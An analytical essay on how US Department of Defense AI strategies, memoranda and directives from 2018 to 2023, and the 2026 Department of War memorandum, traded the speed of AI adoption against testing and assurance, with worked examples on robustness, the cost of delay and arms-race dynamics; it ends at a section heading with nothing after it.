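# Speed and assurance in US defense AI strategies, 2018 to 2023

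## The documents and what force they had

The United States Department of Defense wrote its first strategy for artificial intelligence in 2018. Over the following five years, its leaders added ethical principles, memoranda, a revised directive on autonomous weapons and a second AI strategy. These documents called for the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, because China and Russia were investing in it for military purposes, and for that AI to be reliable, tested and ethical. These demands can conflict because testing takes time. A competitor may field a capability while American testers are still checking theirs, but untested AI may fail the people who depend on it.

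Pentagon officials speak of delivering at the "speed of relevance", meaning soon enough to matter against a competitor. The counterpart to speed is assurance, the evidence and procedures that justify trusting a system to do what its makers intend, and nothing else, in the conditions where people use it.

The *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* defined AI broadly, as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", whether in purely digital form or as the software behind autonomous physical systems. Its examples are mostly mundane, such as software that predicts when parts of an F-16 or a Bradley fighting vehicle will fail, software that extracts information from imagery, and the automation of repetitive office work. Weapons that select their own targets also fall under the definition, but the Department already had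 a separate rule for them.

### Strategies, memoranda and directives

How binding each of these texts was depends partly on what kind of document it was. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), an instruction cited here as amended in May 2019, lists five kinds of "issuances", the texts in which the Department codifies policy: directives, instructions, manuals, administrative instructions, and directive-type memorandums, which are stopgaps that normally lapse within twelve months. Issuances apply to the Department's "components", or parts, such as the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. Strategies are not on the list, either in that instruction or in its successor, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), issued under the Department's new name.

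The Department's inspector general comments on each issuance, lawyers under the General Counsel review it, and a named office has to keep it current. Under the 2019 text, staff also process an issuance for cancellation on its tenth anniversary unless someone approves an extension. Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons, is an issuance of this kind. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 with the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Department's second-ranking official. It cancelled a directive of the same name from 21 November 2012, which had passed its tenth anniversary two months earlier. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, described the new version in his annotated edition as the first major policy update since then. A directive assigns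 responsibilities to particular officials, and an official who skips a required step breaks a Department rule, even if a strategy calls for speed.

A memorandum from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary is quicker to produce and less settled. It can make policy outside the Department of Defense's issuance process, but the policy is expected to move into an issuance within twelve months unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary directs otherwise. Hicks signed two relevant memoranda in May 2021. *Creating Data Advantage* (Department of Defense, 2021), dated 5 May, set out five "data decrees" on matters such as sharing and storage, put the Chief Data Officer in charge of carrying out the Department's Data Strategy, and required a series of reports between 15 June and 1 October. Three weeks later, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense,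 2021) reaffirmed the five AI Ethical Principles that the Department had adopted on 21 February 2020. It stated that the principles apply to all of the Department's AI "of any scale", in business systems as well as in war, and ordered a plan for putting them into practice, with a first version due in 90 days and a final one in 150.

The 150-day deadline fell on 23 October 2021. The plan, the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), is dated June 2022, and according to the label on the official file, Hicks signed it on 15 June, almost eight months after the deadline. The working council may have finished on time and the draft then waited for approval. Either way, the memorandum was binding in that people produced what Hicks had ordered, but its dates were flexible in practice.

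Strategies set aims and priorities, and much of their force comes through money. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), which covers all of military policy and gives AI only a small place, says that the strategy "underpins" the planned budgets for fiscal years 2019 to 2023. That gives the strategy real influence, but it doesn't give an inspector a standard to check a program against. The 2018 AI summary consists largely of "we will" sentences, such as "we will encourage rapid experimentation", and it is hard to see how a component could violate one.

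The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is a little firmer, since it required components to name the office responsible for carrying it out within 60 days of publication. Beyond that, they were to tailor the work to their missions, the laws that govern them, and their own assessment of how mature their data were. Supporting policies were to be "minimally prescriptive".

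So most of the pressure for speed appears in documents that state aims, while some of the safeguards appear in a document that states rules. The rules did not necessarily have more influence, since a program manager may feel a budget priority every week and consult a directive once. The division is also inexact. Hicks's data memorandum was an order, and she wrote in it that "speeding these efforts is imperative". The Responsible AI Pathway is about safeguards but is called a strategy, and its authority comes from the memorandum behind it and Hicks's signature. The rule on weapons did incorporate the ethical principles. In its release on the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense listed consistency with the principles and with the Pathway among the requirements for systems that incorporate AI.

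The table lists the nine texts in order. Two of its dates rest on news reports. Garamone's *DoD Official* (2018), from the Department's own news service, reports that Secretary Jim Mattis announced the National Defense Strategy on 19 January 2018. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), then Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved the AI Strategy in June 2018, and the public summary followed on 12 February 2019. The release date of the last text comes from the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). Congress had required the National Defense Strategy as a replacement for the Quadrennial Defense Review, according to Brookings' *How to read the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018).

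| Date | Document | Who issued it | Whom it bound | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2018 | National Defense Strategy (public summary) | Secretary Jim Mattis | No specific rule on AI; guided budgets for fiscal 2019–2023 | Quadrennial Defense Review |
| June 2018; summary 12 February 2019 | AI Strategy (public summary) | Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan | Aims for all components; no enforceable rule in the public text | Nothing; the first of its kind |
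| 21 February 2020 | AI Ethical Principles | The Department, under Secretary Mark Esper | All of the Department's AI, as Hicks restated in 2021 | Nothing; an addition to existing law and policy |
| 2020 | Data Strategy | The Department | Aims for all components | An earlier version; the Department calls this one "revised" |
| 5 May 2021 | *Creating Data Advantage* (memorandum) | Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks | All components, with due dates for reports | Nothing; carried the Data Strategy forward |
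| 26 May 2021 | *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (memorandum) | Hicks | All components, with deadlines for a working council | Nothing; reaffirmed the 2020 principles |
| June 2022 | Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway | Responsible AI Working Council, over Hicks's signature | A plan for the components, on the authority of the May 2021 memorandum | Nothing |
| 25 January 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | Hicks; the policy office originated it | Binding on those who develop or use autonomous functions in weapons | The directive of 21 November 2012 |
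| Cleared 27 June 2023; released 2 November 2023 | Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy | Chief Digital and AI Office, with a foreword by Hicks | Aims for all components; a duty to name a responsible office within 60 days | The 2018 AI Strategy and the 2020 Data Strategy |

Two offices did much of the work behind these texts. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Department set up in 2018, was to deliver AI tools to the forces quickly and coordinate AI policy, including ethics and safety. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) replaced it in February 2022. In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks gave the new office the lead on strategy and policy for data and AI, had its chief report directly to her, and told it to "break down barriers" to adoption. The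 CDAO also inherited the JAIC's authorities, so throughout the period a single office had the job of speeding up AI adoption and much of the job of keeping AI responsible.

### What testing means here

Assurance rests largely on tests, and defense testers distinguish two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers who are still designing a system check it against its specification, usually under controlled conditions, then repair any faults and test again. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to find out whether an ordinary crew can do its job with it. The Pentagon has a separate official for operational testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and Hicks gave that office a seat on the council that wrote the Responsible AI Pathway.

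In its 2018 AI summary, the Department of Defense promised to "pioneer" new approaches to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), but did not define the term. As the words are ordinarily used, testing means running the system and recording what happens, and evaluation means interpreting the results. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose. A system built to the wrong specification can pass verification and fail validation.

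That gap arises especially easily with machine learning. Programmers write the rules for conventional software, but a machine-learning system gets its rule from examples. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs match the correct answers for those examples. Many different rules can fit the same examples, and the procedure has no way of picking the one its designers intended. This may not matter on inputs that resemble the training data, where the candidate rules all give roughly the same answers, but on other inputs their answers differ.

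Software that looks for trucks in drone video might be trained almost entirely on footage of trucks on dry ground in summer. (This example is invented, but Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that FedScoop also describes, used AI to help Air Force analysts with such video.) The software may learn to detect the outline of a truck, or it may equally learn to detect the plume of dust behind one, because the two nearly always appear together in that footage. If it relies on the dust, it could miss trucks on snow.

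Some made-up numbers show how a test can miss this. Say the detector classifies 97 percent of images correctly over dry ground and 50 percent over snow, and that 2 percent of the test images show snow. Its score on the test is

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.50 ≈ 0.96.

In a winter campaign where 80 percent of the images show snow, the same detector scores

0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 0.59.

The two lines are for the same detector on different mixes of images. If the specification required 95 percent on the agreed test images, the detector passes verification but is still of little use to a unit in the snow.

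The words "reliable" and "robust" often appear together in Pentagon texts, but this detector is reliable without being robust. It performs correctly and consistently in the conditions its designers built it for, which makes it reliable, but to be robust it would have to keep performing correctly when inputs or conditions change. Conditions may change because of the weather, or because an enemy has worked out what the detector looks for and hides it. An operational test in winter would probably have exposed the weakness, which is a good argument for realistic testing. But testers can only try the conditions they think of and can arrange, and an opponent has good reason to look for the others.

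### What the public can read

The full AI Strategy of 2018 remains classified. The public has only a seventeen-page summary, which the Department released about eight months after Shanahan approved the original. Any claim that the strategy omits something, such as a testing standard or a class of danger, therefore applies only to the summary. The same limit applies to the 2018 National Defense Strategy, whose public version describes itself as an "unclassified synopsis".

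At least one concrete rule seems to have existed outside the public text. FedScoop reported in February 2019 that the AI Strategy came with a requirement for the JAIC to vet any AI project costing more than $15 million. The summary contains no such requirement, so someone who read only the summary would have concluded that the JAIC had no power to vet projects. FedScoop's report does not make clear whether the requirement was part of the classified strategy or of an order that accompanied it.

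The later texts are easier to draw conclusions from. The Department cleared the 2023 strategy and the weapons directive for public release, and the Pathway and Hicks's memoranda are public too, so a topic missing from the public text is missing from the document itself. Classified guidance may still address such topics.

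## The argument for speed

The public case for adopting military AI quickly takes up only a few sentences in each document, and its steps are spread across several of them. It begins with Chinese and Russian investments in AI, which the Department of Defense presented in the 2018 AI summary as a threat to American advantages, without giving any sums or describing anything that either country had fielded. In the National Defense Strategy of the same year, the Department reasoned that much of the important technology would come from commercial companies, so competitors would have access to it too. Inventing something first would no longer be enough, and success would go to the country that "better integrates it and adapts its way of fighting". If rivals are already trying to integrate AI, each month of waiting may let them pull further ahead, so delay is risky even when it looks cautious.

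However, "better" does not mean "sooner". A force that tests a tool for two years and then integrates it well might beat one that integrates it badly after six months. Mattis brought the two ideas slightly closer when he presented the strategy. According to the Department of Defense's account, he described the winner as the country that "more swiftly adapts its way of fighting"; the printed text omits "more swiftly".

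A premise about learning would fill the gap in the argument for speed. If soldiers learn to fight with a new tool mainly by using it, the force that starts earlier will usually integrate it better. The AI summary came close to this premise when it predicted that the most transformative uses would come from users experimenting at the "forward edge", far from central laboratories. That seems plausible and is a good reason to let units experiment early, but it is a much weaker reason to let them depend on a tool in combat before anyone has checked it.

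The argument also applies whether a country is ahead or behind, since it must hurry either to keep its lead or to catch up. In the 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense credited the United States with "strengths that our competitors cannot match", and Hicks's foreword mentioned talent, warfighting experience and systems integration. The same document ends with the warning that "we cannot afford to wait". It is hard to see what news about China or Russia would have counted as a reason to slow down.

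### Where "speed of relevance" came from

The phrase "speed of relevance" had little to do with AI at first. In the National Defense Strategy, the Department of Defense used it in a passage on reforming its business practices, under the heading "Deliver performance at the speed of relevance". The department wrote that it had become "over-optimized for exceptional performance" and delivered decisions, policies and equipment too late. It proposed to put speed of delivery first, upgrade often, and stop accepting "overly risk-averse thinking that impedes change". Shanahan repeated the phrase to the workforce that month in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary January Message to the Team*, and added that "we cannot afford to wait". The 2023 strategy ends with the same words.

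The preface to the 2018 AI summary refers to "the urgency, scale, and unity of effort" that the change would need, and the summary borrows a line from the National Defense Strategy calling for "calculated risk-taking". The 2020 Data Strategy names speed explicitly. It envisions a Department that "uses data at speed and scale for operational advantage and increased efficiency", according to the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary*. David Norquist, then Deputy Secretary, made the same argument for data that had been made for AI. He wrote that adversaries were "racing to amass data superiority" and that the side that made better use of data would gain the military advantage, in a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Issues Strategy to Better Harness Data*.

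By 2023 the phrase "speed of relevance" had become part of AI policy. The Department of Defense used it twice in that year's strategy, first about seizing new technology as it appears and then about contracts, under which companies should deliver solutions "responsibly at the speed of relevance".

Taken literally, the phrase sets a sensible standard, since a capability's relevance depends on when it is needed. If planners expect to need a capability in 2030, a version that arrives in 2029 after three years of testing is fast enough. To use this standard, a program manager would need an estimate of when a rival will field something comparable or when a war might start. None of the public strategies gives such an estimate, so in practice the phrase could only mean "faster than now".

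### Developing, fielding and deciding

The argument has a wide reach partly because these texts apply the word "speed" to three different activities. The first is developing software, or how quickly programmers can write a version, find its faults and improve it. In the 2018 AI summary, the Department of Defense wanted a workforce that runs "experiments daily" and revises its products from user feedback. The second is fielding, or how quickly a finished version reaches the units that will use it. In 2023, the department set the pace for this at "hours or days, not months or years". The third is deciding in combat. The 2023 strategy's intended outcomes include "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

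The speed at which a military fields a system can easily differ from the speed at which it acts with that system. A missile-defense system may take a decade to develop but only seconds to fire. An army might also receive a new targeting aid within a week of its completion, yet take longer to make decisions than before because officers don't trust the aid and check every output by hand.

The reasons for each kind of speed also differ. Quick development lets programmers correct mistakes while they are cheap to fix. Quick fielding delivers a tool's benefits sooner. Quick decisions matter because an enemy may act first. Competition pushes most directly for speed in these decisions, where people also have the least time to catch an error. Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that a rival's machines might make decisions faster, even if the decisions were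 bad, and the other side would then feel that it had to speed up too. He compared this with stock trading, where automated systems have set off sudden crashes in milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, and asked whether a "flash war" could escalate in the same way.

The 2023 strategy blurs these differences, largely through its use of the word "decision". The 2018 National Defense Strategy had criticized slow decisions inside the bureaucracy. Five years later the Department of Defense promised "better decisions faster, from the boardroom to the battlefield", which covered both a purchase order and an air strike. It also claimed that accelerating adoption would bring "enduring decision advantage". But decision advantage is partly a matter of combat, and fielding tools leads to it only if they work and people use them well, which is what assurance is supposed to establish.

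The strategy also recommends development habits from commercial software, such as short cycles, close contact with users, and the "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to try out. A company that ships a faulty update to an office program can repair it the next day and keep most of its customers. That experience is relevant to the Pentagon's logistics and personnel software, but much less so to a kill chain, where the first error may be irreversible. The Department's answer was that frequent release itself reduces risk, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

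### What delay costs and what haste costs

Near the start of its 2018 AI summary, the Department of Defense wrote, "The costs of not implementing this strategy are clear." It warned that if the armed forces failed to adopt AI, the country could expect irrelevant legacy systems, weaker cohesion among allies, less access to markets, a lower standard of living and growing challenges to free societies.

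Most of this came from the National Defense Strategy, in places word for word. There, however, the Department of Defense was describing the effects of failing to meet the country's defense objectives as a whole, and it blamed legacy systems on a lack of steady investment in readiness and modernization. The AI summary attributed the same effects to slow adoption of AI. The country might well lose allies and markets if its military power collapsed generally, but it is a much larger claim that slow adoption of a single technology would have that result, and the public summary offers no separate evidence for it.

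The summary has no matching paragraph on the harm of adopting AI too early, although it acknowledges that such harm exists. It promises research into systems with "a lower risk of accidents" and concedes that new technology changes complex work in ways that include "new forms of brittleness and error". From this concession it concludes only that insights must pass "immediately" to researchers and that users must take part in development. This is good engineering advice, because users find faults that laboratories miss, but it treats errors as lessons and leaves out the harm they do to people nearby.

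To compare the two kinds of cost, someone has to put them in the same units. Suppose that testers ask for one more year with a system. Let *V* be the value of fielding it a year sooner, *L* the loss if it fails in use, and *d* the amount by which the extra year would lower the probability of failure. The year is worth its delay if

*d* × *L* > *V*, or in other words if *d* > *V* / *L*.

If, for illustration, *V* is 10 and *L* is 200, the threshold is 10 / 200 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A year of testing that cuts the chance of failure from 12 percent to 4 percent saves 0.08 × 200 = 16, which is more than 10, so the Department should test for the year. If the same year would only cut the chance from 6 percent to 3 percent, it would save 0.03 × 200 = 6, which is less than 10, so the Department should field the system now.

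The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. For software that predicts when a truck part will wear out, a failure may do little harm because mechanics still inspect the truck. With *L* at 20, testing would have to cut the probability of failure by 50 percentage points to justify a year's wait. For a weapon that might attack friendly forces or start an unwanted fight, *L* might be 2,000, and a cut of half a point would be enough. If fighting has begun and *V* rises to 40, the threshold for the original system goes from 5 points to 20.

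This model is crude because it allows only a full year of testing or none, and it ignores that thousands of copies of one program share the same flaw, so an enemy who finds it once can exploit it everywhere. Even so, it shows why no single rule about speed could suit everything the Department calls AI. The case for speed is strong for maintenance and office work, which supply most of the 2018 summary's examples, and weak for systems whose failures kill people. The 2018 and 2023 strategies do not estimate any of the three quantities, even roughly, and they recommend acceleration for every kind of AI.

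### Haste on both sides

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, challenged the argument in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Killer Apps* (2019), about two months after the public summary appeared. He accepted that the country leading in AI would gain military and economic advantages, but argued that falling behind is less of a danger to each country than the risk that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

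His example is a government that builds an AI system able to break into a rival's computer networks unnoticed. The first country to deploy such a system would gain a great deal. If the government suspects that its rival is building one too, it may cut testing short, even if the suspicion is wrong.

The numbers from the previous calculation can illustrate the trap. Suppose the value of fielding early, 10, comes entirely from being ahead of the rival, so one side gains what the other loses. Suppose also that skipping the year of testing adds 3 percentage points to the chance of failure, for an expected loss of 6. The table gives the US result first and the rival's second.

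| | Rival tests for a year | Rival fields at once |
|---|---|---|
| **United States tests for a year** | 0, 0 | −10, +4 |
| **United States fields at once** | +4, −10 | −6, −6 |

The United States does better by fielding at once, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if the rival tests, and −6 instead of −10 if the rival skips testing. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip the tests and get −6, although both would have got 0 if both had tested. Each government may have calculated correctly, but each treated *V* as fixed when much of it came from the other's haste.

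In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military competition in AI does not fit the usual definition of an arms race, but that the perception of one could still lead nations to skimp on testing and cause accidents that escalate a conflict. He told TIME that his concern about accidents is a minority view in national-security circles, which tend "to prioritize staying ahead of competitors". His argument is a forecast based on a plausible mechanism. He cited the self-driving car industry as a precedent for cutting tests short under competition, but did not cite a military that had rushed out an AI system and suffered for it.

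The best reply to him is that delay also causes deaths. In the 2018 AI summary, the Department of Defense expected AI to alert the operators of aircraft, ships and vehicles to hidden dangers, reduce the risk to deployed forces, and lower civilian casualties by making military assessments more accurate. If the department was right, some people whom the system would have saved die during each year of extra testing. Delay could also weaken deterrence. A rival that believes American forces have fallen a generation behind may be more willing to start a war, and a war could do far more harm than almost any software failure. The table partly supports this reply, since its worst result, −10, goes to the country that tests alone.

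The reply shows that delay needs as much justification as haste, but it is less convincing as a reason to skip tests. A targeting aid saves civilians only if it works, and the summary's claims concern what AI "can" do or has "the potential" to do. Finding out whether a particular system lowers or raises civilian deaths requires testing it. Deterrence depends on what a rival believes, so a hastily fielded system may well deter for a while, until the rival finds its weakness and learns when to attack. The reply is least persuasive for systems that speed up decisions in combat, and most persuasive for something like a collision warning in a truck, where drivers already have accidents and a false alarm does little harm.

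Scharre recommended more money for safety research, teams that attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, less talk of an arms race, and discussions with China and Russia about which uses of AI are too dangerous. He did not recommend that the United States simply test while others raced. The first two measures would let testers find more faults in the same time. The other two are meant to lower *V* for both sides, which neither can do alone.

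### The weighing made explicit in 2026

From 2018 to 2023, the Pentagon's leaders asked for both speed and safety but did not say how much of one they would give up for the other. Secretary Pete Hegseth did say so on 9 January 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy was one of three memoranda issued that day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

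Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues what its designers and users intend, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* uses it in that sense. Officials also use it for agreement between offices or policies, which is what it means elsewhere in the memorandum. Hegseth described his order as "aligned with" the President's AI plan and wanted existing guidance to align with the memorandum. He may therefore have meant only that components should not wait until everyone agrees. If he meant it in the researchers' sense, he decided in advance how *d* × *L* compares with *V* for every system, without estimating any of the terms.

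Other passages matter for assurance under either reading. Hegseth told officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war, which means giving *V* its wartime value in peacetime. He also called for removing "blockers" in a list that includes data sharing, security approvals, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list continues with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles, though the sentence could also mean that officials should remove whatever slows testers down.

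To deal with these obstacles, Hegseth ordered the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board cannot waive requirements set by Congress, but most of the safeguards from 2018 to 2023 rest on Department policy rather than statute. The memorandum does not exempt the ethical principles, the Responsible AI Pathway or the weapons directive from the board's power. Opinion seems to have shifted since 2018, when Michael Griffin, then head of research and engineering, said that there might be an AI arms race but that "we're not yet in it". Hegseth wrote of "the AI arms race" as an established fact. Griffin's successor Emil Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

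The memorandum also requires the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and the Department of War to treat this as "a primary procurement criterion". Unless a company shares a model before its release, government testers have at most a month to examine it before that deadline, and the next version may arrive before they have finished testing the last one. Hegseth justified the deadline by saying that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". That may be true on average, but a unit that relies on a model for one task needs to know whether the new version still does that task.

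The memorandum launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One is for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that would help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The CDAO must report monthly on these projects' deployment speed and cycle times, and must rank a wider group of projects "by speed and impact". The public text sets no corresponding measure of reliability or of failures in use. Earlier strategies had stated speed mostly as an aim, whereas the memorandum orders it, with deadlines, monthly reports and a board to remove obstacles.

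Adoption accelerated. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, gives the Department's staff access to commercial AI models. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Much of that use is office work, where the case for speed is good. Combat use has also grown. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's commercial model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury.

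The Navy adopted Hegseth's weighing in its own plan, a seven-page Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence signed by acting Secretary Hung Cao. DefenseScoop (2026) reported its public release in mid-July, while MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* gives the date as 15 June. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, the plan repeats the sentence about imperfect alignment and ties it to a "wartime footing". It also calls for an AI War Council by the first quarter of fiscal 2027 (October to December 2026). Navy leaders also intend to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to the official Department of Defense release. This would leave the comparison of *V* with *d* × *L* to the people under the most pressure to deliver.

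The Navy's strategy states in full a premise about learning that the 2018 texts had only partly stated, that over a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". Its main measure of success is "mean time to effect", which GovCIO Media & Research describes as how quickly the Navy turns operational data into results on the battlefield. The measure combines the speed of building software, fielding it and acting on it. A quick strike on the wrong ship would improve the score unless errors were also counted.

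## What "AI safety" meant in these texts

The Department of Defense's 2018 AI summary includes a section titled "Leading in military ethics and AI safety". The section is about a page and a half long and opens by committing the Department to "both near- and long-term AI safety", but it never defines safety. When the summary came out in February 2019, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the Pentagon was promising to use AI only when it was safe, but that the public text did not define that benchmark precisely.

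Readers therefore have to infer the meaning from the actions listed under the heading. In most of them, safety means that the machine rarely fails. But in some passages it means using AI to protect civilians and troops, and in others it depends on countries talking to one another.

### The failures that research was to prevent

The technical part is one paragraph about research into AI that is "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure". The truck detector described earlier was reliable but not robust, since it failed in snow. The other two words have more to do with enemies. In ordinary use, a secure system keeps intruders out, and a resilient one keeps working or recovers if they get in. The Department of Defense defined none of the four words but listed what it wanted from the research: fewer accidents, resistance to "hacking and adversarial spoofing", "less unexpected behavior" and less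 bias. It would also consider "emergent effects" between systems. The paragraph contains no examples, though the armed forces already had some.

In the best-known accident, a US Army Patriot air-defense battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado fighter in March 2003, killing both crew members. The Patriot system was already highly automated. It had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars, and according to Brookings the soldiers fired in self-defense on the computer's recommendation. In early April, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

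These deaths can be explained without machine learning, although pattern recognition does fall under the summary's broad definition of AI. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, attributed the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Cove, an Australian Army website, likewise describes the loss of the Tornado as the result of several problems that compounded one another. Research on better recognition software could have addressed only some of these problems.

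The same campaign provides a fair example of an emergent effect, a problem that arises when two systems interact and that neither would cause alone. Patriot radars locked on to allied aircraft, and the pilots had to treat the lock as a threat. The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* reports that some released chaff to confuse the radar, maneuvered hard and called frantically for control aircraft to make the Patriot break its lock. One US jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review. Testers who examined the radar and the aircraft separately could easily have missed this danger.

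The clearest military example of hacking and spoofing is a fictional scenario in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief describes an Air Force program called Elendil that identifies enemy vehicles in drone imagery. Insurgents hack a contractor's server, steal Elendil's source code, and use it to design patterns that spoof the program into misidentifying vehicles. They paint "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles and "enemy" patterns on school buses, and analysts under pressure order strikes on the buses. The spoofing method has a basis in research, and the brief cites an experiment in which a few small stickers made vision systems ignore stop signs.

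An experimental Air Force target-recognition program behaved unexpectedly in 2021. It did well under perfect conditions but failed badly after a subtle change to them, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. It was right about 25 percent of the time while rating its own confidence at 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said, in a remark that Military Times also quotes. An analyst could have ignored the program if it had reported 25 percent confidence, but one who trusted the 90 percent rating would have planned for 10 false identifications in every 100 and got 75. Newer software can surprise its users in other ways. In Air Force trials of AI that supports human decisions, the algorithms still proposed some bad or nonsensical options, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise,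 Despite Hallucinations*.

Bias can mean statistical error or unfairness to people. Simpson's Air Force program had the statistical kind, in which training data from too narrow a set of conditions produce systematic errors elsewhere. Unfairness matters for the summary because the Department expected to use AI in recruiting. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain" because it had learned to copy the company's past choices. A military that trained software on its past promotions would run the same risk. More varied data might have fixed the Air Force program, but Amazon's tool needed a goal other than matching past hiring decisions.

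### Safety through AI, and safety between countries

Elsewhere in the section, AI is a source of protection. The Department of Defense promised to look for ways to use it "to reduce unintentional harm and collateral damage", mainly by giving commanders a better picture of where civilians are. Building better targeting software counts as safety work in this sense, which can conflict with the first meaning, where AI is a danger and the software itself needs safety work. Elendil, the imagined program, was far more accurate than human analysts but lost that advantage when somebody painted the buses. A Department figure for AI safety spending could therefore include money for finding flaws in targeting software as well as money for building more of it.

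Ukrainian drone makers, by contrast, protect civilians partly by limiting what the software may do. Every company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator because the risk of hitting civilians is too high.

The third meaning concerns other governments. The Department of Defense promised an open dialogue and joint research with other countries "to reduce the chance of misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". It also wanted channels between militaries, and it intended to share its safety procedures so that other nations would develop AI responsibly.

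Another of Arnold and Toner's invented cases shows why communication between militaries might count as a safety measure. An American missile-defense system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors on its own. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Better recognition software would prevent the American mistake, but the Chinese commanders could still misread any other false launch. Contact between the two militaries might prevent that misreading.

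Such openness carries a risk that the summary does not discuss. The more fully a military explains how its systems fail, the more it helps an enemy who wants to make them fail. A military can easily warn that a test is coming or promise to keep people in charge of certain decisions, but sharing detailed results on how to fool a targeting program is riskier.

### Risk in the data documents

The next two texts, the 2020 Data Strategy and Hicks's data memorandum of May 2021, do not use the word "safety". The Data Strategy describes risk mostly as human error. The Department of Defense's systems could not exchange data properly, so people had to bridge the gaps, which added "complexity, delay, and increased risk of error". The department also wanted to automate the tagging and storage of data to reduce that risk. The strategy uses "risk" for cyberattacks as well, and for "risk acceptance", a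 decision to accept a gap in the data instead of repairing it.

The Data Strategy contains one warning about deaths, in which the Department of Defense wrote that without proper context people could misread data, "resulting in potentially fatal outcomes". The remedies were a shared vocabulary and a catalog recording each data set's purpose and limitations. Under the goal of making data trustworthy, the stated danger was that leaders who lacked confidence in their data might decide late or not at all. That passage does not mention that leaders might trust their data too much, as an analyst might have done with Simpson's program.

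Hicks's memorandum has even less on AI safety and does not contain the word "risk". It repeats that data should be trustworthy and secure, and the last of its five decrees covers encryption, monitoring and access control. The other four are mainly about sharing data and making it easy to move between systems.

This was a reasonable way to treat risk in documents about data, and some of it does make AI safer. Protecting training data, for example, keeps an enemy from teaching a program the wrong lesson by altering the data. But good data do not guarantee a good program. The truck detector could have learned to look for dust even if all its images were accurate, correctly labeled and secure. In an appendix to its 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense came close to this problem by asking whether a data set has "sufficient breadth" for its purpose. Footage from a single summer would fail that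 check if the person answering considered winter conditions. The approach has lasted. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* still relies on the 2020 list of seven data qualities, which includes trustworthiness and security.

### From "AI safety" to "Responsible AI"

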